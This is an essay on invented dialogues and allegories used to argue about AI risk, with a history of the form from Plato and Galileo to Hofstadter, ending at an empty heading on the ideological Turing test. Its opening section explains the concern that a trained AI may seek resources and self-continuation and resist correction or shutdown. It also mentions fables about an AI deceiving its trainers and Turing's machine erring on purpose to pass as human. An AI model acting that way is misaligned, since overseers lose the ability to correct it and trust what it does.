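# Invented dialogues and allegories as arguments about AI risk

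## What these dialogues and allegories are and why writers use them

Writers use invented dialogues and allegories to argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In an invented dialogue, one author writes every speaker's lines to argue a point. One speaker is usually a skeptic who voices the doubts the author wants to answer. An allegory is a story whose characters and events stand for something else, in this case AI and the people building it. Short allegories are also called fables or parables.

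Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote many of the best-known examples. He also started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI whose regulars often call themselves rationalists. Most of these texts appeared or found readers there. Gyrodiot and Ravid define such pieces in *Dialogue (format)*, the forum's index page for them: "While the conversation itself is fictional, the subject matter is not." By late 2025 the page listed 58 posts, not all of them about AI. In one, a rocket scientist answers a doubter; in another, two machines dispute whether humans could be dangerous.

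### The argument behind the stories

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Both are harder to achieve in today's AI than in ordinary software because nobody writes an AI model's behavior line by line.

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, run the model on an example and compute a loss L, which measures how bad the output was. The training program then calculates the slope ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over an enormous number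 of examples is called gradient descent. Developers choose the examples and the loss, but they do not choose the finished weights, and they can interpret only a little of what those weights do. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the usual shorthand that researchers can "grow" an AI but cannot program it precisely.

People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous argue that a system may come out of training with a goal its makers never intended, because many different goals would produce good behavior on the training examples. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and keep itself running, since it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. This conflicts with corrigibility. If the system is far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case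 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

When the science writer John Horgan suggested in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016) that such ideas were escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied with an argument about how fast an AI could improve itself. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes the AI clever enough to find another of size kδ. If k stays at one half, the improvements add up to δ + δ/2 + δ/4 + …, which never passes 2δ, and the process fizzles. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each improvement is bigger than the last and the AI reaches superintelligence, an outcome that the mathematician I. J. Good called the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's reasons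 for expecting the explosion were indirect. Computer chess did not stall at the human level, for instance, and our ancestors did not need vastly bigger brains than chimpanzees to become vastly more capable.

Yudkowsky also told Horgan that MIRI's worry would be needless if self-improvement fizzled, if the methods that control weak systems carried over to strong ones, or if all sufficiently advanced minds turned out to be nice. The last possibility contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Lawfare's reviewer finds the central thesis of the 2025 book unproven for similar reasons, asking how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. All of this concerns machines more capable than any now running, so neither side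 can settle it by pointing to one, and writers use stories partly to make up for the missing example.

### How a story carries a conclusion

Here is a short fable, made up as an example. A family adopts a puppy from a shelter and teaches it to leave the cat alone. The puppy learns fast and doesn't touch the cat for months. By the next summer it weighs forty kilograms. One afternoon, while the family is out, the dog kills the cat.

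The fable becomes an argument about AI once the reader has a mapping from the things in the story to the things in the real question. The puppy stands for an AI system, the lessons for alignment training, the forty kilograms for a gain in capability, and the cat for us. Under this mapping, the moral is that a weak AI system's good behavior under supervision is little evidence of how a strong one will behave on its own.

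Most differences between a dog and an AI, such as fur, don't affect the argument, but the origin of their drives does. A dog chases small animals because its ancestors hunted for millions of years, and a family's lessons only cover up a drive that was already there. An AI system starts from random weights, so any drives it has came from training. A skeptic can therefore accept everything in the fable about the dog and still reject the conclusion about AI. A difference that could change the conclusion in this way is called a disanalogy. The fable's author may reply that gradient descent can also install drives nobody wanted. That may well be right, but the dog example doesn't help decide whether it is.

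Mappings can also go out of date. Old tales of genies who grant exactly what the wisher said, rather than what the wisher meant, were long a standard way to explain alignment. *AI Fables* (Bard, 2023), a call for new stories, recommended using them this way. A commenter who had once written such a story objected that it belonged to the years before deep learning, the training of large networks by gradient descent, came to dominate the field. In those years it seemed possible that people would control an AI's goals. A genie at least takes the order, but the commenter thought that nobody now knows how to give a superintelligence an order that still holds once it grows smarter. Another reader disagreed because developers may yet learn how to do this, and then the wording of the wish will matter after all. Whether the genie story still applies therefore depends on what training can do.

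### Why authors choose the form

When Horgan asked him why he writes fiction, Yudkowsky said that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience." His example was Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief based on evidence. He said he can explain a proof of the rule with diagrams, but he has to write a story in which a character uses it to let a reader feel what it is like to reason that way.

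Bard similarly distinguishes conveying an idea from conveying an intuition. People are used to modeling other people, so they picture an AI as a sort of person, and telling them that its psychology may be alien does little to stop them. A story in which characters encounter an alien mind might do more. Bard also wanted to avoid propaganda, and so asked for fables about mechanisms, such as how a system might deceive its trainers, rather than fables with the message that alignment research is good.

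Others are more open about wanting to recruit. The organizers of a fiction contest for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, wrote in *Winners of the Creative Writing Contest* that stories had been key to the movement's growth. For example, they credited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, with introducing many readers to AI risk. Bard's call also led to a contest. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* offered a first prize of $1,500 for a story under 6,000 words, and *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* put the number of entries between 33 and 40.

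The fullest account of why writers use dialogue comes from outside the AI debate. The philosopher Timothy Williamson wrote *Tetralogue* (2015), a book-length conversation among four strangers on a train, and explained why he chose that form in *Strangers on a Train*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. He argues that a student who reads that there are three theories of universals, realism, conceptualism and nominalism, soon forgets which is which. If each theory belongs to a person with a name and a temper, the student keeps them apart and begins to care who wins. Williamson adds that philosophers test ideas largely by discussing them, so a philosophical dialogue shows more of the field's real work than a dialogue about chemistry would.

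These are mostly reasons to expect that readers will understand and remember what they read, not that they will come away with truer beliefs. Yudkowsky himself gives one of the sharpest warnings about the latter.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that people respond to talk of advanced AI by citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the films as historical cases rather than prophecy, as if the war between humans and machines had happened on another planet much like Earth. Fictional evidence is an event in a story that someone treats as showing what happens in reality, although the author chose it. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace the phrase to a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky.

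Part of the complaint is that a storyteller has to pick one outcome and fill in its details, while a forecaster can spread belief over many. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky wrote an unreadable paragraph of science fiction in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Picking one outcome matters because there are so many possible ones. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still in play. In his illustration, a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix*, with humans in capsules, is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities. Evidence worth 98 bits would narrow these to four, and two more bits would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a scenario onto the shortlist, and a discussion that opens with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" skips that step.

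The other part is about framing. Somebody who starts by imagining marching robots asks who will win the war, and is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way people build the first one. Yudkowsky admits to the same mistake. In an argument about brain implants, somebody cited a weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware before noticing that the character didn't exist.

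The interview with Horgan contains a related warning that each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it sound more plausible. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of both that breakdown and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, although P(A and B) can never exceed P(A).

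An allegory avoids some of this, because nobody mistakes a story about a puppy for a forecast. But each parallel between the story and AI is a separate claim, and the moral holds only if all the parallels it depends on are true. Choosing the story carefully doesn't remove the problem, since the choice itself frames the issue. A fable can explain what a claim means, or answer someone who says that something could never happen, provided the reader has reasons outside the fable to think its events are possible. It cannot show that they are likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of forgetting this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics who say that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's own work will destroy the world. They looked for evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and reported finding vague theory illustrated through long parables and analogies.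 In *The Perils of Parables*, an occasional reader of LessWrong complains more broadly that posts there often open with the story and give the principle at the end, when an entertained reader has already accepted the rules of an imaginary world.

### Intuition pumps

Philosophers call stories that work this way intuition pumps, meaning thought experiments built to bring out a particular judgment. Daniel Dennett used the term in a 1980 reply to John Searle, who had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages. The man's replies pass for a Chinese speaker's, yet he understands nothing, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. In a passage that *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes, Dennett said that an intuition pump is typically a persuader or a teaching tool and seldom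 "an engine of discovery." He was blunter in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* of Brockman (1996): "They're not arguments, they're stories." In the video lecture *Daniel Dennett: An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he likens them to Aesop's fables.

Dennett thought most of philosophy's lasting work consisted of intuition pumps, including Plato's cave, and that only a few were downright deceptive. To find those, he borrowed the test of "turning all the knobs" from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The test is to change the details one at a time and see whether the judgment stays the same. In Searle's room, one can vary the system's size, speed, material and accuracy, and what is inside it. Searle wrote of "bits of paper," which suggests something small, but a program able to hold a conversation would be immense and have many layers. Dennett argued that when we consider that whole system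 instead of the man, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

The puppy allegory also depends on details the writer can change. The ending looks like a freak accident if the puppy is a Labrador from a long line of guide dogs, but the reader sees it coming from the first line if the animal is a wolf cub. The breed changes the reader's judgment because it implies what the animal wants before anyone trains it, which is the point in dispute about AI.

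Dennett had another rule of thumb, that a thought experiment is less useful the further it departs from reality. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude a genre full of aliens and talking birds. It seems fairer to ask whether the conclusion depends on the unrealistic details. Length is a separate problem. Some dialogues about AI run to many thousands of words, and readers can test a scenario by varying its details, which Dennett called turning the knobs, only if they can find the details that matter. A reviewer of Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* complained in Times Higher Education that his science-fiction scenarios were so drawn out "that one cannot see the pump for the knobs."

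### Who gets to answer

An invented dialogue may have several characters, but as Williamson points out, it "has only one author," who decides how well the opposition argues. Williamson thought the form itself gives some protection against weak opposition. If an author makes the other side "slow-witted stooges," the drama goes slack, as in a tennis match between Roger Federer and an untalented amateur, and readers notice that the opposition never got to make its best case. This protection depends on readers knowing what a good case would look like.

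Yudkowsky (2024) published an allegory in which human starships find a world of idle Owners and the Owned Ones who work for them. The Owned Ones stand for today's language models, and the Owners dismiss every sign that the Owned Ones might be conscious. When Yudkowsky posted the piece to LessWrong as *The Owned Ones*, one reader called it "unambitious propaganda" and wrote a better speech for the Owners. The speech argues that wild animals suffer in harness because it frustrates their needs, but the Owned Ones have only the drives that the Owners gave them, and so they want to be owned. The reader claimed only that a capable Owner would have made this speech, not that it was right. Another reader defended the story by saying that most people do talk like the Owners. If so, the Owners represent a weak man, the poorest version of a view that some people actually hold, rather than a straw man,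 which distorts a view to make it easy to refute.

Any invented dialogue or allegory about AI raises the questions of whether the form makes a hard argument clearer and whether it lets the author win by inventing a weak opponent.

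## Earlier invented opponents, from Plato and Galileo to Hofstadter

Philosophers and scientists have been writing both sides of arguments for about 2,400 years, and they have used the opponent for very different purposes. Plato, who wrote in Athens in the fourth century BC, used opponents for several of them.

### Plato's respondents

In most of Plato's early dialogues, his teacher Socrates questions someone who claims to know something. Scholars call this procedure the elenchus, a Greek word for testing or refuting. John Cooper sets out its steps in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* (1998). The respondent states a thesis, and Socrates gets him to accept further statements. Socrates then shows that those statements contradict the thesis.

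In Plato's *Laches*, the general Laches defines courage as a kind of endurance. He agrees that courage is noble and that foolish endurance is harmful, so it seems that only wise endurance can count as courage. Socrates then describes a soldier who holds his ground because he has worked out that help is coming and that the enemy is weaker. Laches thinks a man on the other side who stands and fights anyway is braver, although his endurance is more foolish. He gives the same answer about people who dive into wells without knowing how. He has now called foolish endurance both harmful and courageous, which contradicts his view that courage is noble.

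Socrates has shown that the later admissions together imply that the thesis is false, so the thesis and the admissions can't all be true. As Cooper points out, this doesn't show which of them is false, yet Socrates usually carries on as if it were the thesis. Laches could have kept wise endurance as his definition by taking back what he said about the divers. Nicias, another general in the same conversation, later does roughly that when he calls such people rash, not brave.

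The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, an essay that builds on work by the Plato scholar Gregory Vlastos, finds it surprising that Socrates usually insists on sincere answers, since a set of statements is inconsistent whether or not anybody believes it. One reason to want sincerity is that a premise counts for more against a thesis if the people who hold the thesis can't bring themselves to deny the premise. But Plato decided what the general Laches sincerely believes, so a reader who wants to know how much the refutation proves has to ask whether a real general would have given those answers.

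Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, is much harder to handle. He is an ambitious young politician who thinks that the strong should by nature rule the weak and own more than they do. Socrates flatters him as so clever and frank that whatever they agree on must be true. He then points out that the many are stronger than any one man and believe in equality, so by Callicles's own rule equality is naturally just. Callicles accuses him of playing with words and says that by "stronger" he meant better. When Socrates presses him, he changes this to wiser, and then to wise and brave in running a city. Socrates complains that the definition keeps changing, but it also gets more precise, as a real opponent's would.

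Socrates tries an allegory on Callicles. Two men own casks of wine, honey and milk. One man's casks are sound, so he fills them and rests, while the other's leak and he has to pour day and night. Socrates wants Callicles to conclude that a moderate life is happier than one spent chasing pleasure. Callicles isn't convinced. He says the man with full casks has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, because the pleasure is in the pouring. This is a good disanalogy, because a cask has done its job once it is full, and the two men's disagreement is about whether the same is true of a person.

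Eventually Callicles stops cooperating. He says he is agreeing only to end the argument and to please Gorgias, the famous teacher of rhetoric, who is listening. Then he refuses to go on and suggests that Socrates answer his own questions. Plato has Socrates do this, asking whether the pleasant and the good are the same, replying that they are not, and answering himself with "certainly" and "most necessarily" until he has shown that the temperate soul is good. Socrates invites the others to interrupt if he grants himself anything false, but he finishes without Callicles's frank agreement, which he had earlier said would be the test of truth.

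*Cross-Examining Socrates* (John Beversluis, 2000) defends the people Socrates questions. According to Carol Poster's review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2001), Beversluis argues that Socrates steers people into positions they don't hold and then refutes those positions. When Ion, a professional reciter, praises Homer as the best poet, Socrates replies as if Ion had meant the most knowledgeable one. Arguing with the teacher Protagoras, Socrates assumes that anything that isn't just must be unjust, though a stone is neither. He also makes long speeches but forbids them to others. By Beversluis's count, Callicles is the only respondent Socrates never claims to have refuted.

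Poster thinks much of this is right, but objects that Beversluis treats the bad arguments as Plato's mistakes. Plato may have given Socrates weak arguments on purpose, to show the limits of the method. Arieti, in *Interpreting Plato*, similarly reads the *Gorgias* as a play about two one-sided lives, one of words and one of deeds, neither of which Plato recommends. If so, a reader who judges the dialogue by whether Socrates wins has misunderstood what Plato was doing. These readings are hard to decide between because Plato never speaks in his own voice.

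### The dialogue that Socrates loses

In the *Parmenides*, Plato gave his own theory to the character who loses the argument. Socrates, perhaps sixteen years old in the dialogue, explains the theory of forms to Parmenides, a philosopher of about 65. According to the theory, every property has a single, eternal form, separate from the things that have the property. Large things, for example, are large because they "partake" of the form of largeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Parmenides* reconstructs Parmenides' objections one by one. The best known is the Third Man.

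According to the theory, three large things, A, B and C, are large because they partake of a form, L₁. Plato also held that largeness is itself large, so A, B, C and L₁ make up a new group of large things, and the theory requires a form for this group too. No form is identical to anything that partakes of it, so the new form can't be L₁ and must be another one, L₂. Adding L₂ to the group produces L₃ in the same way, and the process continues without end, so the theory implies infinitely many forms of largeness when Socrates wanted exactly one.

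In an earlier exchange, Parmenides asks how one form can be in many separate things without being split up. The young Socrates suggests that it is like a day, which is in many places at once and still one day. Parmenides answers that this is like spreading a sail over a crowd, where each person is under a different piece of the sail, and Socrates gives in. The encyclopedia lists half a dozen scholars who think he shouldn't have, because a day isn't spread over places in pieces the way a sail is. The encyclopedia itself sides with Parmenides, on the grounds that different places get different packets of sunlight. Either way, Parmenides replaced one comparison with another, and Socrates's reply doesn't help a reader judge whether that was fair.

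In Plato's *Parmenides* (translated by Fowler, 1926), Parmenides objects to Socrates' account of the forms but does not reject the forms themselves. He warns that a person who denies them will destroy the possibility of discussion, and he says that Socrates tried to define them too soon, before he had enough training. Plato never says how the account should be revised to meet the objections, and commentators still disagree about it.

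The rest of the dialogue demonstrates the training, for which Parmenides wants a different kind of partner. He chooses the youngest person present, a boy called Aristotle (not the philosopher), who is likely to make the least trouble and whose answers will give him time to rest. Aristotle agrees to eight long strings of deductions that between them prove nearly everything and its opposite. He is one of Plato's most obedient respondents, even though this dialogue contains Plato's toughest criticism of his own theory.

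### Galileo's tides

In 1616 the Catholic Church banned Nicolaus Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. Writing a dialogue let Galileo Galilei present the case for the theory without formally endorsing it. His *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) has three speakers, who meet in Venice over four days. Salviati argues for Copernicus. Sagredo, their intelligent host, is supposed to be neutral, but Salviati usually persuades him. Simplicio defends the older view, from Aristotle and the astronomer Ptolemy, that the Earth stands still at the center of the universe.

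Simplicio shares his name with Simplicius, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, and the name also sounds like the Italian for "simple." A recent series of dialogues about AI names its optimist Simplicia. The historian Schuster (2020) calls Simplicio rigid and rather unimaginative. At the end of the book, Simplicio repeats an argument that Pope Urban VIII, once Galileo's friend, had put to Galileo in 1623, that God could have arranged the universe in any way he liked, so we can't be sure which way he chose. Some readers took the character for an insult to the Pope.

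Kuhmann (2006) notes in *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* that Galileo had published the book in Florence with a formal license from the Inquisition. In 1633 the Inquisition nevertheless convicted him of "grave suspicion of heresy" and banned the book, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. The judges' case was about the motion of the Earth, not the portrayal of Simplicio, but writing a dialogue had not protected Galileo from the charge of holding Salviati's opinion.

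Galileo had planned to call the book a dialogue on the tides, because he thought they proved that the Earth moves. According to Museo Galileo's *Dialogo sopra i due massimi sistemi del mondo*, the Pope refused to let him make the tides its main topic. On the fourth day, Salviati argues that the Earth's rotation adds to its motion around the Sun on the night side and subtracts from it on the day side, so every sea speeds up and slows down once a day. He compares this to a barge carrying fresh water to Venice. The water piles up at the bow when the barge slows and runs back to the stern when the barge speeds up.

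Salviati's argument is lovely but wrong. A barge slows because a force acts on its hull, and the water inside sloshes because that force doesn't act on the water directly. The Sun's gravity changes the Earth's motion, but it pulls on the sea and the sea floor almost equally, so the water isn't left behind. The timing is also wrong, because Salviati's mechanism by itself gives one high tide a day, at a fixed hour. Most coasts have about two, and they come some fifty minutes later each day, in step with the Moon. Salviati explains the extra tide by the length and depth of particular seas.

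The Moon is the main cause of the tides. According to UNLV's astronomy notes, Galileo had never seen an ocean tide, only the small ones of the Adriatic, and his contemporary Johannes Kepler was on the right track. The episode is useful because Galileo had heard of the right answer and put it in the book. Simplicio mentions a churchman who thinks that the Moon draws up a heap of water which follows it, and Sagredo asks him not to waste time on such things. Later, Salviati is astonished that a man like Kepler could believe in the Moon's power over the sea.

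Simplicio's argument, borrowed from the Pope, also looks better in hindsight. It is a poor general reason to doubt astronomy, since it would count equally against every theory. But it is right that the tides could prove the Earth's motion only if nothing else could have caused them, and something else does. Salviati was right that the Earth moves, but the tides were a bad reason to believe it.

Galileo's title also helped him, because it named two chief world systems when there were three in 1632. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Galileo had seen through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which refuted Ptolemy's system but fit both Tycho's and Copernicus's. According to EBSCO's *Galileo's Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, the book "dismisses the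 Tychonic system," and no speaker defends it. Simplicio represented a position that many professors really held, but by then it was easier to refute than Tycho's.

### Hume hides the winner

Readers of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* still argue about which character they are meant to believe, whereas Galileo's readers knew at once. Hume, a Scottish philosopher, kept the book unpublished, and his nephew brought it out in 1779, three years after Hume's death. It is about the argument from design, which infers from the order of nature that somebody designed it.

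Cleanthes defends the argument by saying that the world is like one huge machine, and machines have designers, so the world has one too. Philo answers that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen people build houses, but nobody has seen anyone make a universe, and we have only one to look at. He adds that the world resembles an animal or a vegetable at least as much as a machine, and animals and vegetables grow. A third speaker, Demea, thinks God's nature is beyond human understanding and dislikes the comparison altogether.

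Cleanthes also gets some good lines. He asks Philo whether, if books grew and reproduced like plants, anyone who opened one would doubt that a mind was behind it. The narrator, Pamphilus, reports that Philo looked embarrassed, and Demea breaks in before Philo can answer. Warburton, in *David Hume Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, says that Hume shares the best lines among the speakers, whereas Plato gave them to Socrates. Hume was pleased with the work. Dancy, in *'For Here the Author is Annihilated'*, quotes Hume's remark, shortly before his death, that nothing could be "more cautiously and more artfully written."

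Hume is most cautious at the end. After eleven parts of attack, Philo grants that whatever causes the order in the universe probably has some remote analogy to a human mind. He also calls the quarrel between theists and atheists merely verbal (Mori, 2018, *Hume, Bolingbroke and Voltaire*). Pamphilus then declares that Cleanthes came closest to the truth, but Pamphilus is Cleanthes's student, and SparkNotes warns readers not to trust his verdicts. Scholars disagree about whether Hume speaks through Philo, Cleanthes or none of the characters. Most lean toward Philo, but Hume had a reputation for atheism, so he had obvious reasons to leave the question open.

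Readers of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* have to weigh the arguments themselves, because they can't rely on any character to do it for them. This also means that Hume can't use the book to tell them what to do. Two centuries later, readers still debate which character speaks for Hume, and an author who thinks a disaster is coming probably doesn't want to leave readers that unsure of the author's view.

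### Turing's numbered objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing argued against an imagined opponent but made little use of characters. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then listed nine objections to thinking machines and answered each one.

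Several of the objections Turing answered came from real people. He took the objection from consciousness from a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and the objection that machines never originate anything from Ada Lovelace, who had written about Charles Babbage's planned computer a century earlier. He quoted both, so readers could check whether he had understood them. A mathematical objection relied on proofs by Kurt Gödel and others that any logical machine of a certain kind must fail on some questions. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human mind is free of such limits.

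Turing's list of objections is uneven. He offered consolation instead of an argument to people who hoped that machines couldn't think because the consequences would be dreadful. He took telepathy much more seriously. He believed that the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, worried that a telepathic human could beat the machine at the imitation game, and proposed a telepathy-proof room. Few people would now rank that objection near the top. Searle's Chinese room, which became one of the most famous objections, isn't on the list because it came thirty years later.

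Turing told readers that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and that this was why he had worked so hard to answer opposing views. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, said that Turing meant it less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda."

Turing's paper also contains two scraps of invented conversation, which Hofstadter (2016), in *Dull Rigid Human meets Ace Mechanical Translator*, calls tiny but thought-provoking. In one, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits half a minute and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the slip at that point, but he says later that a machine could make mistakes on purpose to pass for a person. In the other, a witness discusses whether a poet could compare someone to a winter's day, and Turing asks whether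 Jefferson would still call a machine that talked like this a mere contrivance. Turing wrote the machine's lines himself, so in 1950 they were no evidence that a machine could produce them, but they did make clear what he was asking Jefferson to deny. Language models now routinely talk like this, and philosophers still disagree about whether the models understand what they say.

### The tortoise, the crab and the coffeehouse

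Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland* and a logician, published a dialogue about an opponent who cannot be beaten. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise pick three steps from the first proof in Euclid's geometry and ask Achilles to write them in his notebook:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
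- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but says it doesn't yet accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles replies that it must accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles writes it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook contains a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

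The lesson usually drawn is that a rule for drawing conclusions can't be just one more premise, because then another rule would be needed to apply it. Carroll himself states no lesson. It is easy to agree with the lesson when it is stated in a sentence and still miss the problem, but a reader who has watched Achilles fill the notebook knows why adding another line won't help. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody published a reply during Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers now treat the piece as a classic.

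Hofstadter borrowed both characters for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which reprints Carroll's piece and adds new dialogues between the chapters. Many of these dialogues have the same structure as their subject. A crab canon is a piece of music where one voice plays the melody forward while another plays it backward. In Hofstadter's "Crab Canon," the second half repeats the lines of the first in reverse order, with Achilles and the Tortoise trading parts, and a crab appears in the middle.

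Another of Hofstadter's dialogues is an allegory. The Crab boasts that his record player can reproduce any sound. The Tortoise brings a record called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1," and its vibrations shake the machine to pieces. The Crab buys a better player, and the Tortoise makes a new record that destroys that one too. In the next chapter, Hofstadter lists in a table what each part of the story represents. The record player is a formal system of arithmetic, and a playable record is a statement the system can prove. The record that destroys the player is the statement Gödel constructed in 1931, which is true but can't be proved in the system if the system is consistent. The many differences between a record player and arithmetic hardly matter, because the theorem doesn't depend on the story. Hofstadter works through the proof later in the book, so readers who doubt the allegory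 can check the proof itself.

Hofstadter had no proof to rely on when he turned to thinking machines. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), three students discuss Turing's paper: Chris from physics, Pat from biology and Sandy from philosophy. Near the start, Sandy asks whether Chris is still such a skeptic about AI, and Chris rejects the description. Chris likes the field, but thinks that its supporters underestimate the human mind and that computers will never be able to do certain things. Hofstadter lets the doubter explain the doubt before anyone answers it, a small courtesy that many later authors skip.

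The students then argue about whether a machine that passed would only be simulating thought. One objection is that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. One reply is that it would wet simulated people, so whether it counts as a hurricane depends on where the observer is. Another is that thinking may be more like a pattern than like wind and water, in which case a good enough simulation of thinking would be thinking. Hofstadter's sympathies are easy to guess, but readers can see from the conversation itself that the reply about patterns assumes a view of the mind that Chris has no reason to share.

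### Testing a view or delivering it

At the start of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Pamphilus says that two kinds of subject suit a dialogue. One is a truth that hardly anyone doubts but that is important enough to repeat often. The other is a question so obscure that human reason can't settle it. An author with a subject of the first kind only has to convey a truth, so a docile respondent does no harm. Hofstadter's Crab, for example, can be foolish because Gödel's theorem is true regardless of what he says. A docile respondent becomes a problem when an author treats a question of the second kind as if it were the first.

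One way to tell whether an invented opponent tests an argument is to cross out the opponent's lines and see whether the argument changes. Without Callicles's early protests, Socrates would have been attacking a cruder view of who deserves to rule. After Callicles gives up, Socrates supplies the answers himself and the argument continues just as smoothly, so by then Callicles was no longer testing it. The young Socrates of the *Parmenides* passes this check more easily, because the theory under attack is his, and Plato had spent years defending it.

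This check can't catch objections the author never thought of, or those he wrote down but didn't take seriously. Simplicio mentions the Moon, but it makes no difference to Salviati. A harbor pilot from an Atlantic port would have known nothing about Aristotle, but he would have been a much harder opponent because he had to be right about high water every day.

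## Standards for judging an invented skeptic

Philosophers who study argument have named several kinds of bad opponent, and an economist has proposed a test for a good one.

### Straw, weak and hollow men

An engineer might be skeptical about AI risk because she thinks developers will meet most failures in weak AI systems first, and will learn to prevent them before any system is strong enough to do great harm. If an author turns her into a character who says nothing can go wrong, that character is a straw man.

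Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added the weak man, which misleads people about the state of the debate without distorting anyone's words. Many people say that we can always unplug a dangerous machine. An author who answers only them and then claims that the skeptics have no arguments left has refuted a weak man, because the engineer's argument doesn't depend on being able to unplug the machine.

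Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe a third kind, the hollow man, in which the arguer invents a silly view and attributes it to a vague group, often with the words "some say." A version about AI risk might begin, "Some people in Silicon Valley think that a machine clever enough to cure cancer would be too polite to hurt anyone."

Every invented skeptic is a little like a hollow man, since no real person spoke the lines. Aikin and Casey don't think this alone makes an argument bad. A music teacher may tell a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat, and logic textbooks are full of arguments that few sensible people would make. In their account, such exaggerations and inventions become fallacies when an arguer uses them to end a discussion too early or to suggest that the other side is incompetent. By this standard, an author can use a foolish skeptic to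 explain what alignment means, but the argument goes wrong if the author treats the skeptic's mistake as the reason real people disagree.

Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that readers can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct version. Newcomers to AI risk, for whom many of the fables are written, are therefore the least likely to notice one.

### Charity, Rapoport's rules and steelmanning

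The usual remedy is the principle of charity. LibreTexts' *Straw Man Arguments* describes it as assuming the most reasonable interpretation of what someone said, even if it is flawed, before criticizing it.

Dennett recommended a stricter procedure, which he called Rapoport's rules after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic first restates the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially any that most people don't share, and mentions anything learned from the target before offering any criticism. A target in a live argument can refuse to say thanks, but an invented one says whatever the author writes, so the first rule is useful only if the author shows the draft to somebody who holds the view.

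Another remedy is steelmanning, which means answering the strongest version of an opposing view that you can construct, whether or not anyone holds it. An author can conveniently do this alone, but then nobody from the other side checks the result.

### The ideological Turing test

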